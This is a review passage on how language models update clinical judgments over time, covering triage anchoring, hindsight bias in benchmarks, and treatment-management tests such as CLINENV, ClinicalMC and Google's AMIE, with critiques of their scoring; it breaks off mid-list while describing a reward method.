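McCoy and colleagues collected 750 of these questions from ten sets used in several countries and published them in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, they tested ten models and compared them with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 52.1%. The best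 models matched or beat the students on several of the sets but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

The models chose the ends of the scale too often and changed their judgment when the new fact should not have affected it. Models trained to reason at length were especially likely to choose the extremes, which may be why o1-preview did worse than the older GPT-4o. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the preprint of the study, calls that result surprising. McCoy also thinks that some of the tuning meant to make models more helpful has made them more overconfident, according to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*.

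This seems to contradict Zeng and Zhang, whose model hardly changed its judgment when the text only repeated old measurements. The type of added text may explain the difference. A repeated oxygen reading is easy to recognize as a repeat, but a script concordance question introduces a new fact, and the model has to know that the fact has no bearing on the diagnosis.

The test treats the panel's opinion as the right answer, but the panel may be wrong about how much a finding matters. The score also depends on how a person or model uses the scale. If experts rarely choose +2, a model that uses it for "clearly more likely" loses marks even when it would give the same probability as they would. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025. *ER-Reason* (2025) brings the method closer to an unfolding case by linking the questions into a sequence within one real emergency visit, so that a model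 has to revise its judgment at every stage of the same patient's care. An emergency physician wrote each set of questions.

Newer work also finds that models give too much weight to single facts. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) replays real emergency visits for chest pain. In the cases where the models' reasoning failed, one test value decided the diagnosis. Models also shifted towards the wrong diagnosis when Feng and colleagues inserted a misleading finding, even after the evidence had ruled out every alternative to the right one, and they ranked the right diagnosis first less often.

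### Conversations in which later answers hardly count

Models can also give new evidence too little weight. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, using triage conversations, which nurses use to rate a patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Models had written 425 of the conversations from real emergency records, and two emergency clinicians had written another 50. A model rated each case after reading the first four turns, which contain the main complaint, and again at four later points in the conversation.

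Srirag and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They measured agreement with the correct rating by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and gives more weight to large errors than small ones. With the complete written record, the models scored 0.59 to 0.70. Every model did worse at every point in the conversations, and no later scores were much better than those after four turns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the complete records, but its rating got worse as the conversation went on.

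Deleting the opening complaint changed the models' scores, but deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could identify warning signs from the later turns, and they found more in urgent cases than in mild ones. Yet as the four open models read more, they gave the correct rating a lower probability, which by the end was typically two to six times lower than after the first four turns.

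Three experienced clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and could choose when to commit to a rating. They usually waited longer than the models and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, which shows that the conversations contained enough information for an almost perfect rating. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295. GPT-5.5 scored 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.215. Prompts that asked for a plan, votes among several answers, and the models' reasoning modes did not close the gap, and for four of the six models each made the ratings worse.

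Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the complaint, but it differs from being pulled toward an earlier estimate, because at each point the model reads only the conversation so far, not its own previous rating. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end of the conversation, the final scores were the same, even though the model could not have formed a first impression from it. The models seem to rely on the complaint wherever it appears and give too little weight to everything else.

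Some of the error may also come from the sample. The models' ratings clustered at levels 2 and 3. Emergency departments see far more patients in the middle of the scale than at the ends, but Srirag and colleagues chose about equal numbers from each level. Leaning towards the middle is therefore a sensible starting point in practice, but a model should still change its rating after reading that the patient is in serious danger.

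### When models do correct themselves

Models look much better on exam cases. When Fang and colleagues split such cases into pieces, models changed wrong answers to right ones up to 10.6 times as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones. On the MedQA cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 87.7% for its first answers to 93.2% for its final ones, close to the 94.1% it scored on the original text. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B rose from 61.4% to 88.8%, but Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, fell from 36.2% to 29.8%.

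The kind of evidence probably explains much of the difference from triage. An exam case usually ends with findings that fit only one of the options, so a model has to recognize a decisive fact, not weigh several modest ones. Ling tested decisive facts directly. When a model had collected some evidence and reached a wrong diagnosis, Ling added the one missing fact that the model itself ranked highest after reading the complete case. This corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding a comparison fact from the same case. The second-ranked fact helped by 24.8 points and the third by 10.3. (The paper's main text names GPT-5.5 as the model in these experiments, and its appendix names DeepSeek V3.2.)

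When the evidence was weaker, the same model still revised its judgment a lot, but moved only slightly closer to the right diagnosis. Ling asked it for the probability of each possible diagnosis before and after its first three requests for information. The probabilities shifted almost as much as they did after the three best facts, but that of the right diagnosis rose by only 8 points, compared with 30. Uninformative findings should cause small shifts, so large ones in no particular direction are a fault in how the model updates, as well as in what it asks for. However, the probabilities a model reports on request are an imperfect guide to what it would do.

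In Ling's study, average accuracy over the first six steps fell from 70.3% to 44.3% when the facts came in reverse order of importance. The reversed order puts the most useful fact last, so this drop does not show whether order changes the diagnosis once the model has all the facts.

### Are doctors any better?

Doctors also anchor on earlier judgments, so a model's anchoring counts against it only if doctors do better. Zeng and Zhang did not test doctors on their task. Sheppert, Shen and colleagues (2026), in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*, compared models with physicians on written cases with a fixed choice of answers and found more diagnostic anchoring in the models. Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that the models in a *NEJM AI* study showed several known human biases when they made clinical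 recommendations, and that in many cases the effect was larger than in practising doctors.

A forced choice shows whether an earlier suggestion changed the answer, but it would miss a shift from 90% to 60% confidence in the same diagnosis. The short written cases in these comparisons also leave out things that impair a doctor's judgment on a ward, such as a night shift or a colleague who has already told the family. Together with the triage experiment, the comparisons suggest that experienced clinicians anchor less on the opening information than models do when both read the same text.

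As in the scurvy case, an early diagnosis can also affect what evidence a model goes on to collect. *CLIMB* (2026) tests models on simulated patients who have several conditions at once. In 216 consultations by four open models, each patient had two equally severe conditions, and the opening complaint pointed to one of them. At every turn, a separate model call that never saw the doctor model's hypotheses judged how well the transcript supported each condition. The condition behind the opening complaint led by 8 points at the start and by 16 when the doctor model stopped asking questions.

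The margins of error are wide enough that the lead may not have doubled. But since the judge was neutral, any widening came from the questions the doctor model chose. In 46% of consultations, the model stopped without the other condition ever coming up, although it usually had about eight of its 20 questions left. A model like this could weigh every answer correctly and still become too confident in its first idea.

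### Evidence from the future

The studies above assume that the model knows only what a doctor would have known at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an earlier situation in light of how it turned out. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura et al., 2026) examined what happens to a model's judgment when it sees data from later in the patient's course, and Ling cites it as evidence that such data can alter the judgment. This could easily happen in a hospital if a reviewer gives a model the whole record, including Friday's results, and asks how high the risk looked on Monday. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate should use only the evidence available by Monday.

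Hindsight can also get into a test through the text of the cases. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four open models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and had them choose among 50 groups of diagnoses:

| What the model read | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary of the kind that benchmarks use, written by a model from hospital records | 39.7% |
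| Patient history from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Doctors write the discharge summary once they know the diagnosis, and they tend to mention the symptoms that turned out to matter. Deleting disease names from all the texts left the gaps as large as before, and rewriting the triage record as a flowing story raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so neither disease names nor style explains the gaps. The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the database has no notes from the emergency doctor's first conversation with the patient, which would have contained some of the same symptoms. Six models that could also request tests scored higher with the hindsight texts too, though their ranking barely changed.

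If a case's opening description already leans towards the final diagnosis, a model that never revises its judgment will look steady and accurate, so the test won't detect its failure to update. Zeng and Zhang avoided this problem by using only measurements taken before each estimate, which may be one reason their model predicted so poorly.

Zhu and colleagues tested five models in the role of Microsoft's gatekeeper, which can invent test results. Knowing the diagnosis made almost no difference to how strongly the invented laboratory results pointed to it, so there is less reason to worry that such results give the diagnosis away. Models that followed gatekeeper instructions produced results with only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic signal in real ones. A model that hardly revises its diagnosis after such a result may therefore be interpreting it correctly.

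## Can models manage treatment over days and visits?

For the 61-year-old woman with pneumonia, many of the decisions came after the diagnosis, from stopping the blood thinner to arranging the repeat X-ray. Most tests of models end before any of these decisions. The few that continue give very different results depending on how they score the models. Models get most treatment decisions wrong when scored against what a hospital's doctors ordered. But specialists who grade models' plans call most of them appropriate, and in one experiment they rated the models' plans at least as highly as those of primary care doctors.

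### Hospital stays cut into decisions

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CLINENV*, used the MIMIC-IV database to follow patients from admission to discharge. They took 3,509 hospital stays by 1,809 patients and cut them into 9,297 stages, each of which ends in one or more decisions by the hospital's doctors. They prepared each stay as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the discharge note and lists the decisions the doctors made, such as starting a drug or doing a procedure.
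2. It searches the time-stamped record for the moment of each decision.
3. Everything the hospital recorded between one decision and the next becomes the new evidence for a stage. Continuing a drug that the patient already takes does not count as a decision.
4. A program copies the drug's name or the procedure's code from the hospital's own data, and this becomes the reference answer.
5. Every case closes with a stage in which the model gives the discharge diagnoses.

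At each stage, the model under test can question four sources, all simulated by GPT-5.4-mini. The patient describes the complaint and medical history in lay language. The nurse reports vital signs, fluids and the drugs given so far. The laboratory returns a result if the hospital ran the test, and the fourth source summarizes earlier hospital stays. The model can make one request per turn, for up to 60 turns, before it submits its decisions. Lu and colleagues tell it how many drugs, procedures and diagnoses to submit, so it gains nothing from a long list. Before the next stage, they show it what the hospital's doctors decided, so a wrong drug choice at one stage does not carry over to the next.

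In one of these stays, a woman came in with chest pain and fatigue. Her blood count was low and her red cells were small, which suggests a lack of iron, perhaps from slow bleeding in the gut. GPT-5.4 questioned her, ordered a blood count and chose an endoscopy of the stomach, as her doctors had. At the second stage, both the model and the doctors started her on iron tablets. The third decision in the record was to give her tramadol, a painkiller, for her rib pain.

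The second stage also exposes a weakness of the simulation. GPT-5.4 asked the patient whether she had had an endoscopy, which was the decision at the previous stage. She thought not, and the nurse found no record of one. When GPT-5.4 asked about her chest pain, she said it had gone, but her doctors' next recorded decision was to treat it. The simulated patient knows only the complaint and history from admission, so its answers about what has happened on the ward or whether a treatment has worked are made up. This matters because a patient's account of how she feels is often the best evidence that a treatment is working.

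### Partial credit for a similar drug

The hospital had given this woman ferrous gluconate, and GPT-5.4 chose ferrous sulfate, a closely related iron salt. To avoid counting such answers as plain errors, Lu and colleagues give partial credit based on the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification, an international system that sorts drugs by the part of the body they act on and then into ever narrower groups. A program first compares the action, which can be start, stop, switch or adjust. A wrong action scores 0. If the action is right, the score depends on the narrowest group that the two drugs share. With "start ferrous gluconate" as the reference answer, the rule works out like this:

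| Model's answer | Narrowest shared group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start ferrous gluconate | Same drug | 1.0 |
| Start ferrous sulfate | Oral iron salts of the same type | 0.8 |
| Start intravenous iron | Iron preparations | 0.6 |
| Start vitamin B12 | Drugs for anemia | 0.3 |
| Start heparin | Drugs acting on the blood | 0.1 |
| Stop ferrous gluconate | Wrong action | 0 |

Heparin, a blood thinner, could be dangerous for a woman who may be bleeding, yet it scores higher than a painkiller for her sore ribs, which would score zero. The rule measures how similar two drugs are, not how harmful they could be. For diagnoses and procedures, Lu and colleagues convert the model's words into a billing code, then compare that code and its broader categories with the recorded ones.

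These are the scores of five of the seven models. The highest possible score is 1:

| Model | Diagnosis stages | Management stages | Drugs alone | Procedures alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

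Lu and colleagues conclude that models find it far easier to diagnose a patient than to commit to a course of action. The best model scores about three times as high on the first task as on the second, and the other models score at least 2.5 times as high. But the two scores use different scales, and several features of the test widen the gap.

The management score is low mostly because of drugs, which make up about three quarters of the management decisions. GPT-5.4's overall management score of 0.17 matches the average of its drug and procedure scores, weighted by the number of each. On procedures alone it scored 0.38, which is closer to its 0.51 on diagnoses.

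A model can also get much of its diagnosis score without working out why the patient is in hospital. The stays average more than five discharge diagnoses each, and the most common are long-standing conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, acid reflux and diabetes. The simulated patient can report many of these as medical history, so the model only has to write them down.

For each drug decision, the model has to predict both the action and the drug. GPT-5.4 chose the right action for 56% of drug decisions and scored zero on the rest, whatever drug it named. Always answering "start" would have been right for 79% of the recorded drug decisions, but the seven models chose the right action for only 53% to 73%. When GPT-5.4 chose the right action, its average credit works out at about 0.17, less than the 0.3 for naming a drug from the right therapeutic group. Lu and colleagues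 are right that models usually name the wrong drug, but choosing the wrong action also lowers their scores a lot.

The models' drug scores are also close together, with all seven between 0.07 and 0.10. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, narrowly came first, although GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead on diagnoses and procedures. Because the drug measure ranks a model from 2024 above one from 2026, it probably depends more on guessing a particular team's next order than on skill in treating patients.

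### Why the later stages go so badly

GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.21 at the first management stage to below 0.03 by the fourth, and the other models' scores also approached zero. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to reasoning, arguing that it becomes progressively harder for models to make decisions that fit a growing record of earlier ones. The decline cannot come from a model's own mistakes accumulating, because the model always sees the real earlier decisions.

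Part of the collapse may also come from models that keep making requests until they run out of turns, since a model that does this before submitting a decision scores nothing. In Lu and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 made about four requests per stage at the start of a case and more than fifty by the late stages, where the limit is 60 turns. With an average that high, many of its attempts must have come close to the limit or reached it. This would be the opposite of the hasty answers in MedEVM. Lu and colleagues could check this by reporting how often each model ran out of turns.

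The patients and the decisions also change from stage to stage. Only a stay with at least five stages, counting the closing diagnosis, can have a fourth management stage, and such patients tend to be sicker or more complicated. By then the doctors have already started the obvious drugs, and continuing a drug does not count, so the remaining orders are harder to predict, like the tramadol for rib pain. A doctor reading the same record would probably also guess fewer of the later orders, but Lu and colleagues have no scores from doctors to show how many.

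Across stages, a model's information coverage was almost unrelated to its score. The correlation was 0.08, and 0.04 for GPT-5.4 alone (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Lu and colleagues take this to mean that models lack judgment more than information. But coverage counts every fact equally, and in Ling's experiments a single well-chosen fact helped more than a dozen requests did. GPT-5.4 obtained 89% of what the nurse knew but only 25% of the laboratory results, which often decide a treatment. Across the seven models, those with higher coverage did make better decisions, with a correlation of 0.87, although stronger models may do better at both. Lu and colleagues also built a mode in which the model receives all the evidence at once. Comparing the two modes would show how much better questioning could improve decisions.

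### Several rounds of treatment

The patients in *ClinicalMC* go through repeated rounds of treatment, called courses. The 5,804 English cases, taken from published case reports, average 5.1 courses each, and the 1,275 Chinese cases, taken from hospital records, average 3.4. In each later course, the model recommends tests, assesses how the patient is doing and plans the treatment. In the main experiment, the model sees the correct answers to all earlier steps.

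The study scores treatment by the overlap between two lists, the measures the model proposes and those in the reference answer:

overlap = items on both lists / items on either list

Suppose the woman's reference plan for Friday has four items, and a model proposes six, two of which match. The two lists contain eight different items, so the overlap is 2 / 8 = 25%. Every sensible extra measure lowers the score. These are the results for four of the models and for the human baseline:

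| | First course, English | Later courses, English | First course, Chinese | Later courses, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.2% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 12.9% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Medical student | 83.1% | 92.1% | 79.4% | 84.5% |

The researchers attribute the drop in scores after the first course to the growing record, in which repeated tests and treatments make it harder to see the patient's present state. Some of the drop may come from how they made the reference answers. The records lacked a first treatment plan, so GPT-4o wrote one from the diagnosis, the tests and the complaint, and medical students and clinicians then checked it. The later plans follow the treatment the patient actually received. A model's plan is likely to resemble another model's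 plan more closely than a hospital's, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, lost the largest share of its score.

A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing later courses with one another. Among English patients with six courses and Chinese patients with three, most models' treatment scores fell gradually over the courses, while their assessments of the patient's condition improved. In the later English courses, GPT-5-mini's assessments overlapped with the reference by 60%, but its treatments overlapped with the recorded ones by only 4.7%. In the Chinese cases, the figures were 84% and 4.2%.

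The human baseline is weak because it comes from one medical student, who answered 100 randomly chosen cases. The student averaged 87.5% over all tasks in English and 85.0% in Chinese, while the best model scored just under 50% in either language. The student's 92% overlap with someone else's free-text treatment plans is hard to believe as a measure of skill, because experienced doctors who plan treatment independently rarely agree so closely. The student also did better on later treatments than on choosing a hospital department, and may have had a better idea than the models of what form the answers should take. The gap of about 80 points on treatment is therefore not a reliable measure of the difference between models and clinicians.

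The researchers also ran 100 cases per language in which models relied on their own earlier answers. In English, the average scores of three models fell by 9 to 14 points. In Chinese, the scores of a different set of three rose by 1 to 4 points. The researchers attributed this to the Chinese cases being shorter and simpler, so that earlier answers may have served as hints. In this experiment, once a model made an error, they marked every later task in that case as invalid. This lowers scores whether or not the model's reasoning gets worse, so the English drop is weak evidence of how errors spread.

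Neither set includes patients who died, and the researchers also removed English patients who did not improve. A doctor most needs to change course when treatment is failing, and the test lacks some of the hardest examples of this.

### A whole simulated hospital

*CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a complete hospital visit. The model plays a triage nurse who sends the patient to a department, then a specialist who asks questions and orders tests, and finally a doctor who makes the diagnosis and plans treatment and follow-up. It can send the patient back for more tests or call a meeting of other specialists, whom it also plays. It writes a note after each encounter and relies on those notes at the next one. This is closer to a real handover than keeping the whole conversation in context, since anything the model leaves out of its notes may be lost.

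The nine models were current in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the whole pathway for 95% of patients, GPT-5 for 93% and Llama 4 Scout for 75%. Some models got stuck in reasoning loops and never moved to the next step. This happened so often with some reasoning models, including one from the Qwen3 family, that Zhu, Huang and colleagues excluded them. The patients came from difficult published cases, and GPT-5 had the right diagnosis among its first three for 45% of them. It also ordered far more tests than the original doctors had, and used only 7% of the results.

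The study scores treatment on whether the plan takes the individual patient into account, where the best score was 31%, and whether the follow-up plan is suitable, where the best was 51%. It does not score whether the treatment is correct, so it adds little to the comparison between diagnosis and management. Its published example has the same flaw as the woman's endoscopy. A 72-year-old with a lump on the scalp had four scans, but the simulated patient then told the specialist that no scan had taken place. The model found the results in the record and continued.

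### What survives when experts grade the plans

*CLINENV* and *ClinicalMC*, like other tests that replay real cases, count a reasonable alternative to the recorded treatment as wrong. In another of Lu and colleagues' examples, a patient with an inflamed pancreas was in severe pain and could not eat. The model's choice of which drug to start differed from the record, one being intravenous fluids and the other the painkiller hydromorphone. The model scored 0, although a doctor might well order both.

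Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with practice, but argue that this does not affect comparisons between models on the same cases. This is a fair defence of the ranking, though the nearly flat drug scores weaken it, but it does not justify comparing diagnosis with management. Two doctors who agree that a patient has pneumonia may choose different antibiotics, so a test based on the record penalizes disagreement more heavily in treatment than in diagnosis.

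Doctors' scores on such tests would show how much of the gap this explains, and such scores exist for diagnosis. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) introduces MIRA, an agent that works through more than 500 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV in a simulated record system. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs, schedules procedures and arranges admissions, choosing among more than 85,000 options. According to Nature Asia, its diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians. Even for diagnosis, then, the physicians differed from the record in about one case in five, and they would probably differ more often for drugs. However, MIRA's cases cover only the emergency visit, not the days after it.

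Another way to avoid the problem is to have experts judge the plans, as *ClinicalMC* did for a sample of 100 patients. Three clinicians with more than ten years' experience graded the models' decisions out of 10 without knowing which model had made them. DeepSeek-V3.2, without its reasoning mode, received 9.0 in English and 8.75 in Chinese. On the automatic measure, the same model's treatments overlapped with the reference by only 11% in the first English course and 5% in the later ones. The grades covered diagnosis and assessment as well as treatment, so they don't show that the treatments alone deserved a 9. The graders may also have been generous, because every model got full marks for safety on the English cases, even one that scored 5.6 overall.

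Yano, Kakizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, had specialists grade each step separately, so diagnosis and treatment can be compared directly. They gave four models from 2025 nine published cases of kidney disease in three parts: the first findings, the test results, and then the treatment given and the patient's response. The models answered nine questions along the way, from summarizing the problem to planning what to do if the patient got worse. Four nephrologists scored the answers 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which model had written them.

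The two weakest steps were treatment planning, with a combined score of 6.58, and listing possible diagnoses at the start, with 6.56. Revising the diagnosis after the test results was one of the two strongest, at 7.50. Treatment therefore scored about 12% lower than the revised diagnosis, compared with two thirds lower in *CLINENV*. The 12% is a rough figure because the kidney cases are few and the nephrologists often disagreed with each other, but it suggests that the record-based tests make the gap look several times larger than it is.

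The remaining failures involve adapting when a patient's condition changes. Yano and colleagues report that the models did not adequately change their treatment plans when a patient with nephrotic syndrome, in which damaged kidneys leak protein, suddenly developed nocardiosis, a serious bacterial infection. Doctors often treat nephrotic syndrome with drugs that suppress the immune system, so a new infection can mean that the treatment itself has become dangerous. The existing plan then has to be reworked, because adding an antibiotic may not be enough.

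Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia who studies how doctors decide on treatment, expects such a difference. In *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026), he compares diagnosis to matching a patient against a familiar pattern, which models do well, and argues that management depends on setting priorities among options. Models can help doctors with those priorities, however. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the trial of management reasoning with physicians, which found that access to a model improved generalists' decisions in difficult cases, largely by prompting them to consider facts specific to the patient. It also cites an experiment in which general cardiologists worked on complex cases with AMIE, Google's medical research system. The quality of their management rose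 in 64% of cases and fell in 3%. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) describes cardiologists using AMIE for anything from looking up a single fact to building arguments for and against a plan. These results are for doctors using a model, on cases that each needed only one assessment.

### Three visits with Google's AMIE

The best evidence on follow-up comes from Palepu and colleagues, who built a version of AMIE to manage disease across visits. *Nature* published their study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, in June 2026, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

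AMIE divides the work between two agents, both built on Google's Gemini models. One runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a light model from 2024. It talks to the patient and keeps a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan, which it carries from one visit to the next. The other agent can spend up to a minute reasoning. It searches 627 clinical guidelines, reads about six of them in full, drafts four plans and merges them into one, with a citation for each recommendation.

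Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in 100 invented scenarios from five specialties. Trained actors played the patients over text chat. Each actor went through a scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without being told which was which. Each scenario had three visits, and at the second and third the actor reported new symptoms, test results and the response to treatment. Specialists in the relevant field then graded the transcripts and plans without knowing their source.

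| Share of plans that specialists rated favorably | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment precise enough, AMIE | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| Treatment precise enough, doctors | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| Treatment follows guidelines, AMIE | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Treatment follows guidelines, doctors | 75% | 76% | 81% |

A precise plan names the drug, the dose and the duration, rather than just mentioning an antibiotic. At the first visit, 88% of AMIE's plans were appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the doctors' plans. The doctors caught up at the later visits, where the differences were not statistically significant. Doctors were 3 to 4 points better at avoiding unnecessary tests at the second and third visits, but these differences were not statistically significant either. In ratings of management skills such as monitoring and shared decisions, the two tied in about half of comparisons,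 with AMIE typically ahead in 42% and the doctors in 8%.

AMIE did not get worse from visit to visit, whereas GPT-5.4 got worse from stage to stage. AMIE also used a much older model, so progress in models can't explain why it looks so much better than GPT-5.4 did in *CLINENV*. The difference probably comes from the grading, the guidelines AMIE could consult, and the scenarios, which Palepu and colleagues wrote to have definite answers. The specialists also rejected about a quarter of the doctors' plans at the first visit, so doctors' management scores well below perfect when experts grade it.

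The comparison favours AMIE in several ways. The scenarios followed British guidelines, while the doctors worked in India and Canada. Doctors normally enter orders through software that offers standard doses, but here they typed them, which may be one reason their plans looked vague. Text chat is also unusual for them. But Palepu and colleagues note that the visits were a day or two apart, although the stories covered weeks or months, which made it easier for the doctors to remember the patient.

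*Nature* also released the referees' comments in its *Peer Review File*. One referee, a physician, read the transcripts and found a doctor who diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions. Colleagues who saw the example shared the referee's concern about the doctors used as the baseline. The same referee tried AMIE and found it slow, with many questions like those a medical student would ask. The referee had earlier noticed that AMIE's plan for a rare adrenal tumour omitted genetic testing and did not consider whether the patient was in a hypertensive crisis. Another referee objected that the study did not compare AMIE with ordinary models, so readers can't tell how much its special design contributes. The referees also questioned a reported difference of 100% against 98% in suitable follow-up advice, with a p-value below 0.001. A gap of two cases in a hundred pairs can't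 be that significant, so some of the study's statistics need care.

AMIE did less well on a separate test of drug knowledge with 600 multiple-choice questions. Gemini drafted the questions from American and British drug references, and pharmacists corrected them and rated their difficulty. On the harder half, AMIE scored 57.9% when it could look up the references, and primary care doctors who had the relevant drug label scored 47.8%. On the easier half, AMIE scored 73.8% and the doctors 67.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was unusually hard because Palepu and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini could not answer without the reference. Even so, a system that often misses such details with the source available needs a pharmacist or a program to check its answers.

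### What happens after the plan

In all of these tests, the patient's course is fixed in advance. AMIE's actors reported the response to treatment that the scenario specified, whatever AMIE or the doctor had prescribed. Lu and colleagues tell the model what the real doctors did, and the next set of results follows from that. A patient could therefore improve even if the model chose an antibiotic that could not work. The tests can show whether a model makes a sensible plan from an updated record, but not whether it would notice and correct the effects of its own bad plan, which is a large part of looking after a patient for a week.

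There is very little evidence on how well models manage treatment beyond a few weeks. *CLINENV* and *ClinicalMC* stop at discharge. AMIE's scenarios span months, but they compress that time into three short visits and a few pages of chat, and the patient's news between visits mainly concerns the original complaint. None of these studies required finding a slow decline in kidney function across ten years of results, or working out that a patient with diabetes had stopped taking a drug because of its side effects. Some AMIE scenarios included patients with several diseases and patients who withheld information, which are common problems in chronic care. Palepu and colleagues hope that such a system could help patients with heart failure and diabetes receive the treatment that guidelines recommend, but they did not test this over a real course of either disease.

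Long records add a problem that these tests barely cover. A patient with a chronic disease may have hundreds of notes by different doctors, some of them out of date or wrong. *CLINENV* gives the model summaries of earlier stays on request, and AMIE summarizes its own earlier visits. Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios lack most of the searching through old charts that real care requires. To judge the shadow on the invented woman's repeat X-ray, a model would need her smoking history, both images and the date of her last scan, and it would have to reconsider a diagnosis that everyone had treated as settled.

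## Can training or added checks make models better at this?

Some researchers add checks around a model without changing the model itself. Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors and Cao and Chen's disease profiles raised diagnostic accuracy this way, but Zeng and Zhang's rule against a model's old estimates did no better than deleting those estimates. Other researchers have trained the model further, moved the weighing of evidence into a separate probability calculation, or put expert reasoning into the prompt. All three approaches raised scores, but the gains from training usually shrank outside the training setting.

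### A virtual clinic made from hospital records

Hospital records hold no results for tests that nobody ordered, so *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiagGym, a model that makes them up, as Microsoft's gatekeeper does. DiagGym is a small Qwen2.5 model trained on 114,239 patient records from MIMIC-IV to predict each test result from the patient's history, the earlier results and the final diagnosis. It returns a result for any test in about half a second. Three physicians read 100 of its simulated workups, and a majority judged 95 clinically coherent, compared with 54 of DeepSeek-V3's.

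A second model, DiagAgent, then practises in DiagGym. At each turn it either orders a test or gives a diagnosis. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many courses of action and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = correct diagnosis + relevant tests + few turns

Qiu and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on examples, in which the same model learned to copy real workups written as conversations. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on 750 MIMIC-IV cases. F1 measures how well the tests the model ordered matched those in the patient's record.

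| Training | F1 for tests | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 34.9% |
| Copying real workups | 0.40 | 47.6% |
| Practice, rewarded for the diagnosis | 0.35 | 58.3% |
| Practice, rewarded for diagnosis and tests | 0.44 | 62.7% |

Training by practice worked better than training by copying, and the reward for relevant tests mainly improved the choice of tests. On 1,507 cases from other sources, DiagAgent scored 63.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.1%. The patients were new, but the test results still came from DiagGym, a simulator that was given each patient's final diagnosis. DiagAgent may have learned to read DiagGym's results in particular, which would give it an advantage over models that had never used the simulator.

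Qiu and colleagues also evaluated the models without DiagGym. They gave each model the real results up to some point in the workup and asked for the next test. On MIMIC-IV cases, the share of suggested tests that the doctors went on to order was 44 percentage points higher for DiagAgent than for the next best model. On the outside cases, its lead over GPT-4o was 13 points. Part of the larger lead probably comes from DiagAgent having learned what one Boston hospital usually orders.

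### Credit for a single test

A reward that depends mostly on the final diagnosis gives little guidance about the steps before it. One workup may reach pneumonia with an X-ray and another with an X-ray and six pointless blood tests, and both earn full marks for the diagnosis. Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, estimate how much each test contributed:

1. At each step of a practice case, they sample the model's next move several times. If it keeps choosing the same one, they leave the step alone. If its choices vary, they examine the step.
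2. They take up to four of the moves it was considering and let the model continue from each one four times, for at most three more steps.
3. Each continuation scores 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, minus deductions for the number of tests, their price and any requests for unavailable tests.
4. The reward for the move the model actually made is its average score minus the average for all the moves considered.

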